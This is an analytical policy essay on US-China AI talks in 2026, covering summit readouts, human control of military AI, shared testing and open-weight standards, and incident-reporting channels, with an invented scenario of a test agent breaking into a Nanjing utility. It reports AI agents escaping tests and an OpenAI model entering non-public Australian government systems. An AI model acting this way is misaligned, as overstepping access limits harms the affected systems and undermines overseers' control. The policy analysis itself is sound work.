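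He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on 20 September. CNA reported Bessent's assessment in *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). The only sentence on AI in the Chinese account came at the end: "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues."

Diplomats and technology officials had led the Geneva talks, but trade negotiators led these. China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That description is accurate in a narrow sense, but it also puts Geneva in a separate series, leaving the two governments with no obligation to resume those talks where they stopped.

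Officials had little time before Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations said the two sides had therefore left specific issues until November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster.

The two governments published separate lists of results after the summit. The American wording below comes from Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and the Chinese wording comes from Xinhua (2026), *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*.

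| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two versions nearly match, apart from the name of the technology. Officials had evidently negotiated the wording, which makes this the firmest understanding since Lima, but its content is modest. In the Chinese version, the dialogue exists "to exchange views", the lowest of the four levels. The channel had not yet been set up, and Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

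The disagreement over the name could matter later. Researchers generally reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities. A future administration that adopted this narrower meaning could argue that an accident with an ordinary agent was not an "SI incident". The risk is small as long as the officials who run the channel share a working definition.

The name for the technology also helps show how far to trust one government's account of a joint decision. The White House reported that the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also noted. China's list, which appeared the same day, used "AI" throughout, so the Chinese government did not act as if it had agreed. Xi may have accepted Trump's use of the term without adopting it himself.

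The Chinese list also included an agreement that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum is not about AI, but it could be at least as useful as the AI Dialogue in a crisis that AI had made worse, because the people who command ships and aircraft would be talking to each other.

CBS News reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. Even an exchange of views may be useful. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former US officials argued in July that AI talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China presumably hopes to learn the same about the United States, so each side has reason to attend but also to say little.

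### Who agreed to what in Shenzhen

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the presidents would "advance" the new dialogue at the Shenzhen meeting, and that the two sides expected to exchange good practice for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" of the technology, The Straits Times reported.

On 20 November, the day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had gone further and agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". According to the Chinese readout, Xi called for human control of AI, but it does not mention armed forces or record that Trump agreed.

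Readouts often leave things out, so the omission does not prove that Bessent was wrong. Xi may have accepted the idea in conversation and preferred not to publish it. But the same Chinese readout records one agreement, the plan for strategic stability, and could easily have included a second. China had also published the nuclear understanding from Lima. And the Chinese government had already declined once that autumn to repeat something the White House described as agreed.

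Most likely, the presidents discussed human control of AI and broadly agreed, and Bessent then described the result in more definite terms than Xi had. Outsiders should treat his account as an American report of an understanding until China confirms it.

### What "involved", "major" and "control" require

The promise would be hard to apply even if Xi accepted every word. According to AsiaOne, Bessent gave more than one version of it in the same interview.

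| Wording | Who has used it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Both governments, 2024 | Warnings and advice that lead to the decision |
| Humans "involved in any military decisions" | Bessent, 2026 | How much say the human has |
| SI not "autonomous for major military actions" | Bessent, 2026 | Which actions are major |
| AI "always remains under human control" | Xi, in the Chinese readout, 2026 | Who controls it, and how |

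"Any" and "major" lead to very different rules. A rule that humans must take part in any military decision covers a patrol boat's automatic gun, while a rule limited to major actions may exempt it. Bessent also gave a third version, that no major operation should be "launched" without a human. If an admiral orders a blockade and leaves a fleet of drones to decide which boats to fire on, this version permits everything the drones do, because a human launched the operation.

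This gap matters for containing escalation. Neither government is likely to let a machine start a war on purpose. A small encounter that goes wrong, such as a drone firing on a boat near Taiwan, is a more realistic danger, and the word "major" would exclude it. Kahl's proposal that a person approve any use of weapons in routine encounters would cover it.

"Involved" and "control" also mean different things. The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 was involved but controlled very little. A commander who limits drones to a certain area and can recall them at any time has real control without taking part in their individual decisions. An agreement could require involvement, control, or both, and Xi's and Bessent's wording doesn't settle which.

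Existing policies suggest that both armed forces could accept the broad language without changing anything. The Pentagon requires that its autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this does not require a person to approve each shot. In a 2018 paper for UN arms talks, China defined lethal autonomous weapons very narrowly. Among other things, they must work without any human involvement from start to finish and be impossible to stop, which excludes any weapon with an off switch.

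A vague principle can still be a useful start, because officials who want a stricter rule can now quote their own president, or at least his treasury secretary. But a stricter rule will not necessarily follow. In the two years since the Lima understanding was reached, neither government has published any detail on how it applies.

### The November round and the Miami summit

No public record shows that the AI Dialogue's November round took place. Neither government is known to have announced a date, a delegation or a result.

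There were early signs of uncertainty about the dialogue. China's Foreign Ministry had announced the talks in May. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked the ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026).

On 6 November, He Lifeng spoke by video with Bessent and Greer. The Chinese summary, as reported in Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), covered trade, the results of the two earlier summits and China's "serious concern" about recent American restrictions. It did not mention AI, although the next round of AI talks was due that month. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), in Caixin, still described the round as set for November.

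The two sides may have met quietly. Bessent and He were both in Shenzhen on 19 November, and China's list had promised only an "exchange", so a conversation beside the summit could count. The round may also have been delayed after the chip rule of 16 November, or because nobody had finished preparing it. No good evidence favors one of these explanations over the others. A delay of a few weeks would matter little in itself, since the talks planned in May also started late and did take place.

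玉渊谭天 listed three unresolved subjects for November: shared grades of AI risk, rules for reporting incidents, and wider participation by China and other countries. It said the two governments first needed to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. Without those definitions, an official who wants to use the incident channel has to guess whether the other side will think the event warrants a call.

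Trump and Xi have one more chance to take this up in 2026, when they meet in Miami. China's September list confirms that each president intended to attend the other's summit. Their meeting may matter more than the G20. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that the United States had removed much of the substance from the group's agenda.

Tariffs will probably take up much of the meeting. AsiaOne expected the meeting to settle the fate of the truce and the planned cuts in import duties, and did not mention an item on AI. The presidents could still make progress on AI with little effort, by setting a date for the next round or publishing the Shenzhen understanding in one text that both governments have approved.

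Abiri argues that the two countries should turn next to what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong.

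## Which global standards for generative AI could reduce escalation

A US-China agreement on what developers must do before releasing a powerful model would need a standard, meaning a requirement exact enough that American and Chinese officials applying it to the same case should reach the same answer. Most of what the two presidents have accepted is less exact. For example, "AI should stay under human control" is a principle. It states an aim and leaves each government to decide what satisfies it.

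A law requires people to do something and penalises those who do not, and it often relies on a standard for the details. An arms limit caps what a state may own or do. The naval treaty of 1922, which eased the rivalry between Japan and the United States for a time, contained both limits and a standard. To cap the size of warships, the signatories needed a common way to weigh them, so they agreed to include a ship's crew, guns and ammunition but not its fuel. Around 1930 Italy built heavy cruisers well above the 10,000-ton limit and declared that they complied. Italy broke the limit because it gained from heavier ships, but it had no reason to want its own way of weighing them.

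### Four kinds of standard

Standards can define a shared vocabulary. In 2022, a joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, two international bodies that publish voluntary technical standards, published a common set of AI terms. The United States and China both take part in the committee.

Technical and management standards describe how to build or run something. A technical standard might specify where in an image file a program should record that AI made the image. An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known management standard for AI, assesses the risks of its AI systems, assigns responsibility for them and keeps records. Auditors can certify that it does so, and China has adopted the text as a national standard. But the standard sets no limit on what a model can do, so a certified company could still release a model that is very good at breaking into networks.

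A test method specifies how to measure a model, including the tasks, the number of attempts and whether safeguards are on. These choices can greatly change the result. Kimi K3, for example, completed a simulated network attack in one attempt out of ten. If every attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of success, a laboratory that measured success per attempt would report 10 percent, while one that measured the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would report 65 percent. Officials who did not know that the methods differed might conclude from these figures that one model was far more dangerous than another.

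Rules on use govern what people do with a model. Examples include a ban on using AI to interfere with nuclear command systems and a requirement that a person approve each use of weapons. Some of these rules resemble arms limits.

### Why some standards need policing

Suppose a country gains *g* by secretly breaking a rule, and would lose *L* if others caught it, which happens with probability *d*. It does better to comply when *dL* is greater than *g*. If *g* is 3 and *L* is 10, it will comply only if it expects more than a 30 percent chance of getting caught. For some standards *g* is negative, because the whole benefit comes from matching what others do. If a company secretly used its own file format, for example, nobody else could read its files. Such standards are self-enforcing, since countries follow them even when *d* is zero.

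Self-enforcing standards, which neither side gains by breaking, suit two governments that distrust each other. Xiao writes that Western governments expect rules and transparency to build trust gradually, while Chinese diplomats more often treat trust as a precondition for cooperation. Self-enforcing standards require little trust at the start, so the two governments do not need to resolve this difference first.

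A common definition of a "serious incident" would need almost no enforcement, because neither government would gain by privately using another. The Chinese announcement of the incident channel, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), mentions "AI-related incidents" without defining them. The two governments could agree, for example, that an incident is serious when an agent acts on outsiders' computers without permission and its operators cannot stop it within an hour. An official who used a different definition would misread the other side's messages. A duty to report such incidents would be harder to enforce, because a government can avoid embarrassment by keeping quiet. The definition would still help when a government wanted to send a warning.

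A content-labelling rule looks just as harmless but needs much more policing. Since September 2025 China has required visible labels on AI-generated content that could mislead people, and hidden marks in the file data. Several American companies support a technical format that also records how a picture or video was made. Platforms that want to read each other's labels would follow a common format without enforcement. In a crisis, though, the danger is a forged video of, say, an admiral ordering an attack near Taiwan, and the forger will leave out the label. Others' compliance may even help the forger, because viewers who are used to labels may assume an unlabelled video is genuine.

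Marking genuine messages would be more useful in that situation. A government that sends a warning wants the other side to believe it comes from the right office, so it has good reason to attach an agreed digital signature. The signature would not show that the warning was true.

| Kind of standard | Example | Gain from a secret breach | Danger it could reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Definition of a serious incident | Almost none | A malfunction taken for an attack |
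| Technical and management | Checks that a test network is isolated | Some time and money | Agents escaping from tests |
| Test methods | Attempts and tools allowed in a cyber test | None in private use, but possibly large in reported results | Misjudging a rival's progress; biased military advice |
| Rules on use | A person approves each use of weapons | Possibly large in combat | Fast escalation in a small encounter |

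Rules that would restrain the most dangerous conduct usually need policing. Self-enforcing standards reduce the risk of escalation earlier, by preventing accidents or making them easier to explain.

The formula oversimplifies by treating each country as a single decision-maker. A company in a hurry may skip an isolation check that its own government wants done. But the government can enforce the check at home without letting foreign inspectors in. This makes isolation checks one of the more promising subjects for a common standard, especially after the escapes of summer 2026.

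### China's rules and American tests

China regulates generative AI mainly by imposing obligations on providers. Its interim measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must keep their output in line with "core socialist values". Those whose services could influence public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The measures do not cover research and products that the Chinese public cannot use.

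A technical document of February 2024 set out how to do the assessment. It lists 31 risks, from threats to state power and other breaches of socialist values to discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights. The provider must test the model on at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

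Under the 2024 document, providers should also watch for models that can deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malicious software or biological and chemical weapons, but the document sets no pass mark for any of these. A good result therefore shows that a service is unlikely to embarrass the authorities, but provides little evidence about whether the model could attack a power grid.

China has since widened its rules. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) mentions updates for humanlike chatbots and for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. It also cites Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, who considers recent guidance from a technical advisory committee a realistic public assessment of Chinese models' weaknesses.

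American policy has moved away from mandatory requirements. Jamy's *Emerging US-China AI arms race undermines their leadership in global standards* describes President Biden's October 2023 order, which required developers to share safety test results with the government. Trump rescinded it. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now tests models through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its existing partners. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so evaluators can see what the model can do.

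On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The Federal Register text requires a classified process for measuring models' cyber skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order also rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence.

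The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a shift under the order from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protection from cyberattacks. The order gives the Treasury, which also runs the talks with China, a leading role in this work. In Beijing, Bessent can therefore discuss testing as an official with responsibility for it at home.

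| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Is testing compulsory? | Yes, for many public services | No |
| Main concern | Forbidden or harmful answers | Dangerous capabilities, especially cyber |
| Safeguards during tests | On, since the test counts refusals | Often reduced or removed |
| Is the method public? | Largely | The cyber benchmark is classified |

These differences will make it awkward for the two sides to exchange good practice in testing, which Bessent expects them to do. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework, one part of the American method, in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

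### What they could test together

Both countries worry about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, but these subjects are not equally easy to share.

Biological misuse is probably the easiest area for political agreement, because neither government gains if a terrorist learns to make a pathogen. MacCarthy and Schonander propose that the two countries exchange methods of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. They cite an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, refused requests about biological weapons less reliably than American models did. They point to Soviet-American work on verifying arms control as a precedent, though they accept that the comparison is imperfect. Because a weapon-maker could learn what to ask from a good list of test questions, the two sides could exchange the design and scoring of a test without sharing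 the questions.

Loss of control also looks like a suitable subject for global standards. No government wants its own AI agents to escape, and each can use a better test on its own models whatever the other does. If the two governments shared evidence that hurried development is dangerous, they would need less trust in each other to show restraint.

Cyber is the hardest of the three. Both governments want to stop criminals from using AI hacking skills, but both want those skills for themselves. The NSA, whose director applies the American threshold, breaks into foreign networks as part of its work. Its benchmark would show China which abilities American intelligence finds alarming, so Washington is very unlikely to share it. A public test on an invented network, like the one British and American evaluators used for Kimi K3, would avoid part of this problem, but each side would learn less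 from it.

The two governments cannot share a test of political content. Beijing treats control over chatbots' political answers as part of regime security. In the United States, a July 2025 order requires the models that federal agencies buy to be free of what it calls ideological bias. Neither government would accept the other's examiners on these questions. They can leave political content out of shared testing if the tests for weapons and loss of control are scored separately rather than combined into one overall pass mark.

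Shared test methods might not reduce tension. They would reassure a government that overestimates its rival but alarm one that underestimates it. If a common test showed that Chinese models were two months behind American ones rather than eight, Washington would probably tighten controls. Common methods are easier to justify for testing whether models are safe to operate than for testing which country is ahead.

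### A common rule for open-weight release

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so a rule must apply before release to be useful. Such a rule would be the most direct way to serve Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that in May the two governments planned a protocol of best practices for this purpose.

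A workable rule might have three steps:

1. The developer tests the model as a hostile user would run it, with the safeguards removed and after extra training on dangerous material.
2. It compares the result with a level of skill that both governments have agreed on, for example in helping a non-expert make a pathogen.
3. If the model exceeds that level, the developer withholds the weights. For cyber skills it might delay the release instead, while the makers of widely used software repair the flaws the model can find.

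A delay would help both countries, since American and Chinese companies use much of the same open-source software.

Breaches would be unusually easy to detect. Anyone can download the weights and repeat the test, and CAISI already evaluates Chinese models without Beijing's help. In the formula above, *d* would be close to 1, so compliance would depend mainly on the penalty. But testers would discover a breach only after the release, when the harm might already have begun. The rule would also cover only published models, so it would not restrain either government's use of secret ones.

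The main difficulty is that the burden would fall mostly on Chinese developers, who rely more on open weights. A single threshold for all models would seem neutral but favor closed-model developers, who could meet it by monitoring customers and blocking dangerous requests, which open-weight developers cannot do. Cai Cuihong objects to using security as an all-purpose reason to restrict open-source models, and that objection has some force here. Open models also help defenders, as Hugging Face's team found.

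Beijing has begun to worry about the spread of its own technology. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries have proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, citing the risk that AI could escape control or spread improperly. That reason is close to the American one. If China decides to keep its most dangerous models closed anyway, it would give up much less by accepting a common rule. A narrow rule on biological weapons would be the easiest to accept, because few customers choose a model for its ability to help make them.

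### Where governments could agree on standards

The two governments disagree about who should write the rules. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi asked for coordination at the same meeting and had called in July for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

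Trump's position is compatible with the talks his officials are holding, because a voluntary test method agreed between two governments is not global regulation. But his position means that voluntary, bilateral proposals have a better chance in Washington, whereas Chinese officials generally prefer bodies in which developing countries also have a voice.

The United Nations is the broadest forum for discussing AI standards. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue where governments discuss it. Neither can impose rules, and both deal only with non-military uses. China has supported both, but the United States voted against the panel's members when the assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026. The panel could still produce common definitions that scientists in both countries use, but American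 officials would have little reason to adopt them.

China has also founded its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), through an agreement that representatives of 29 countries signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing Caixin, describes it as a push to shape governance outside the UN system, with Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among its members. The agreement itself commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of a 2023 Chinese initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*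 (2026).

WAICO's stated aim of AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair" is a principle. If the organisation later writes test methods, its members could adopt them widely, and many of those members may use Chinese models. But the United States is not a member, so those methods would do little to build trust between Washington and Beijing.

Separate efforts on military AI have produced weaker results. In February 2023 the United States issued a political declaration on responsible military use, and 31 countries had endorsed it by that November, Jamy wrote. China was not among them. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the parties to a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed in Geneva to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, but left open whether it would be binding.

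About 100 countries had wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Some observers suggest negotiating elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did that in 1997 and won a treaty, but the United States, China and Russia never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might save lives in other wars but have no effect on a US-China encounter near Taiwan.

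Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers report risks and incidents, independent experts can check them, and AI stays out of the hands of bad actors. These are still principles, but Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered the Institute's expertise to other countries.

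The institute has the technical skill to write a usable test method. The United States and China both belong to the G20, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort needs the support of both. Trump's opposition to global rules is one obstacle, so a voluntary method has a better chance than a binding compact. Another obstacle is that the institute tests Chinese models jointly with CAISI, so Beijing may see it as an American partner rather than a neutral referee.

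### Standards as a contest for influence

Some sceptics think talks on standards only continue the rivalry in another setting. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times (2026), argues that Washington is using the AI talks to promote global rules that would permanently disadvantage other countries. Xiao is more measured but reports that many in China believe the American-led system of rules is exclusive and meant to contain the country's development. An American sceptic could similarly see WAICO as an effort to win over developing countries before anyone else writes the rules. The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) described the two sides competing over the agenda in October even while they discussed making AI cooperation a result of the Shenzhen meeting.

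Standards give advantages to whoever writes them. A company whose products already meet a new standard saves the cost of changing them, and may collect patent fees from companies that have to change theirs. In 2003, China ordered that wireless devices sold there use its own encryption standard, WAPI. Foreign companies would have had to obtain the technology through selected Chinese firms, some of them competitors. The US government treated the order as a trade barrier, and China suspended it in 2004. In 2006, ISO's members rejected WAPI as an international standard. The dispute added to the tension between the two countries.

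A contest over which standard to use can still leave both sides better off than having none. Suppose each country can use an American or a Chinese test method, with these invented benefits:

| | China uses the American method | China uses the Chinese method |
|---|---|---|
| US uses the American method | US 3, China 2 | 1 each |
| US uses the Chinese method | 1 each | US 2, China 3 |

The United States and China will argue about which method to use, but once both use the American one, China would lose by leaving, since its benefit would fall from 2 to 1. The same is true for the United States if both use the Chinese method. The agreement is therefore self-enforcing once they reach it.

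This result changes if a government cares enough about its rival's gains. Suppose China subtracts a fraction *w* of the American benefit from its own. The common American method is then worth 2 − 3*w* to China, and separate methods are worth 1 − *w*. China prefers the common method only if *w* is below 1/2. If *w* is higher, China will reject a common standard even though it would be better off with one in absolute terms.

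The objection is therefore strongest where a standard shifts money or power. It applies to a broad rule on open weights, which would weaken the main way Chinese developers win users, and to any cyber threshold set by the NSA. It is much weaker for a definition of a serious incident or a check that a test network is isolated, because writing those gives hardly anyone a commercial or military advantage. Negotiators can also narrow the gap between 3 and 2 by drafting a text together or by taking one part from each country's existing practice. For instance, a single method could combine China's published scoring rules with the American practice of testing with safeguards off.

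## Channels for reporting AI incidents

An incident channel lets officials in one country quickly tell another country that an AI event was an accident, or ask whether it was. If a company loses control of an agent, its government can warn the country where the agent has gone. A government that finds an agent in its own networks can ask about it before deciding how to respond.

Such a case has already happened between friendly countries. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. The company found no evidence that the model reached patients' records. Australia is an American ally, so its officials had little reason to suspect an attack, but Chinese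 officials would have had much more if the model had entered one of their systems.

Governments already use other kinds of line:

| Line | Who uses it | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' hotline | Heads of government and their closest aides | Managing a crisis that could lead to war | Washington and Moscow, 1963; Washington and Beijing, 1998 |
| Military line | Defence officials and commanders | Encounters between ships, aircraft and troops | US-China defence telephone link, 2008 |
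| Routine notification | Duty officers | Planned events, such as missile launches | US-Soviet risk reduction centres, agreed in 1987 |
| Incident channel | Not yet announced | AI events that could look like attacks | US-China, agreed in September 2026 |

None of the older channels is well suited to reporting an AI agent that has escaped human control. Staff on both sides would take a call between presidents as a sign that the matter is grave, which may be misleading if the incident is a software test. Officers on a military line know ships and aircraft better than server records. Routine notification works for events that the sender has planned, so it doesn't suit an unplanned escape.

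### What is public about the September line

According to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026), US officials announced plans for the line before Trump and Xi met in Washington, and the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The Chinese statement on the summit's results was a single page with few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

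Bessent gave the fullest public description of the channel in a speech on 10 November. As EconoTimes reported it, either government could use the channel to warn the other without delay if its own country's models caused a serious incident. The description does not cover how a country that finds an intruder could ask the other about it, or whether the other would have to answer.

It is also unclear which country should report an incident involving an open-weight model. If a criminal in Brazil runs a downloaded Chinese model on a rented American server, Beijing and Washington could each expect the other to report the attack. Bessent has complained about attackers using "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne, but Chinese officials may not regard a foreigner's use of a published model as a Chinese incident. A rule that assigns reporting to the country where the operator or server is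 located would probably work better than one based on the developer's nationality, because someone there can switch the agent off.

Neither government has announced that the channel is working.

### What the two governments still have to settle

Nobody has said who will staff the line. The Treasury leads the AI talks for the United States, but it does not monitor computer networks overnight. The NSA has the technical skill, but it also breaks into foreign networks, so Chinese officials would have reason to doubt its messages. Beijing also has to choose an agency. Matt Sheehan pointed out in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023) that China's internet regulator had led the drafting of domestic AI rules while the science ministry had led the delegation to the Bletchley summit, and that the two had different skills and concerns. The trade officials who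 now run the talks are a third option. Whoever answers needs to understand server records and be able to reach senior leaders within an hour or so.

The two countries also have no agreed threshold for a serious incident. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned that officials could misread a technical event as an attack if the countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a shared idea of how to respond. A threshold based only on how long an agent runs out of control would miss some dangerous cases. An operator might stop an agent after 40 minutes, but engineers who found it in a power grid could still believe that spies had been there. A better threshold would include how the event is likely to look to the other country. For instance, it could cover any unauthorised entry into the other country's power, banking or military networks,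 whatever the damage.

If the reporting threshold is too low, staff will receive so many trivial alerts that they may overlook an important one. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests building up gradually through "selective sharing", starting with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Officials could practise on the escapes of summer 2026. Each side would write down which ones it would have reported and how soon, and the two sides would then compare answers. This would reveal disagreements about the threshold without exposing secrets.

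How soon one government can warn the other depends partly on when it learns of the incident itself. A California law passed in 2025 gave large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. Loss of control counted only if it caused death or injury, so an AI agent that entered a foreign utility's systems without hurting anyone might not qualify. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 gave operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a major cyber incident. Beijing could therefore know about an intrusion on the day it happened, before Washington had heard from the company responsible.

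Leaving the decision to companies is risky because a company bears the embarrassment of a report but only part of the harm from silence. Suppose admitting an accident does the company 2 units of harm, while mistaken retaliation would do the country 20, of which the company would bear 5. If a report always prevented retaliation, the country would gain from one whenever the chance of retaliation was above 10 percent, but the company would gain only above 40 percent. At 25 percent the company would keep quiet, although the country would be much better off if it reported. These figures are invented, but the gap between the two thresholds is a good argument for making reports to the government compulsory. Trump may resist such a rule. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition, Bessent says* (2026), he said in September that he was reluctant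 to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The governments have also not said what should follow an alert. In a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The country that owned the weapon also had to make every effort to render it harmless. A similar promise for AI could require the operator's country to have the agent stopped, preserve its records and tell the victim what the agent had copied or changed.

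### An invented accident

In this invented case, it is 9 p.m. on a Tuesday in San Francisco and 1 p.m. on Wednesday in Nanjing, China. An American company is testing an agent by telling it to break into an imaginary electricity company. Someone has left the test machine connected to the internet, and the agent finds a real utility in Nanjing that uses the same software. In both versions below, the company and the utility notice the problem at the same time.

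| Hours after entry | Without a channel | With a channel and a duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters through an unpatched server and copies staff passwords | The same |
| 2 | The utility's engineers trace the intruder to the United States and alert Beijing | The same |
| 3 | The company notices the traffic and stops the agent | The same |
| 5 | The company's lawyers advise it to say nothing until it knows more | The company calls an American duty officer |
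| 6 | Chinese officials see that the intruder has gone quiet and suspect it left a hidden way back in | A Chinese duty officer receives the times, internet addresses and passwords involved |
| 10 | A Chinese cyber unit prepares to enter an American utility in return | The utility's engineers check the message against their own records |
| 20 | Washington learns of the accident from a journalist | The utility has changed its passwords, and the two governments are exchanging questions |

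The two versions diverge at hour 5, when the company either calls its own government or does not. If it does not, even a perfect line between Washington and Beijing would make no difference, because the American official would have nothing to report.

Stopping the agent makes matters worse in the first version. The company is right to stop it, but Chinese officials who see the activity end abruptly cannot tell whether a company shut down its agent or a skilled spy got what they wanted and went quiet.

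American officials might stay silent even if a channel existed. If an American AI system had exploited a software flaw to break into a Chinese power grid, reporting it would mean admitting the break-in, and members of Congress might accuse the officials of telling Beijing what a frontier model can do. An intelligence agency might also object if it already used the same flaw to get into Chinese networks, because it would lose that access if the warning led the utility to repair the flaw.

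Chinese officials might choose not to ask, because asking would reveal how quickly they had detected the intruder and how well they could trace it. They might prefer to watch for its return. Managers at the utility might also play down a breach they expected to be blamed for.

Even if the American message arrived, Chinese officials might well disbelieve it. The United States spies on foreign networks, and a runaway test would be a convenient cover story. Accurate times and addresses would show only that the sender knew about the intrusion, and a spy would know about it too. Details of the flaw and the stolen passwords would be more persuasive, because a spy would prefer to keep them secret. Even these would not prove that the intrusion was an accident, since a spy with several ways in could give one up and still have access.

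The message could still help people who did not believe it. Engineers could use its details to block the route the agent had used and look for changes it had made. Officials who were less worried about the grid could then wait another day before deciding whether to retaliate. But if American and Chinese ships were facing each other near Taiwan that week, waiting would seem more dangerous, and the message would probably help much less.

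### Two Cold War arrangements that worked

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took around twelve hours to reach President John F. Kennedy. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent coded telegrams through Western Union, whose messenger collected them by bicycle. The next year the two governments set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. It carried text rather than voice so that each side could write in its own language and the other could translate carefully. Operators sent test messages every hour.

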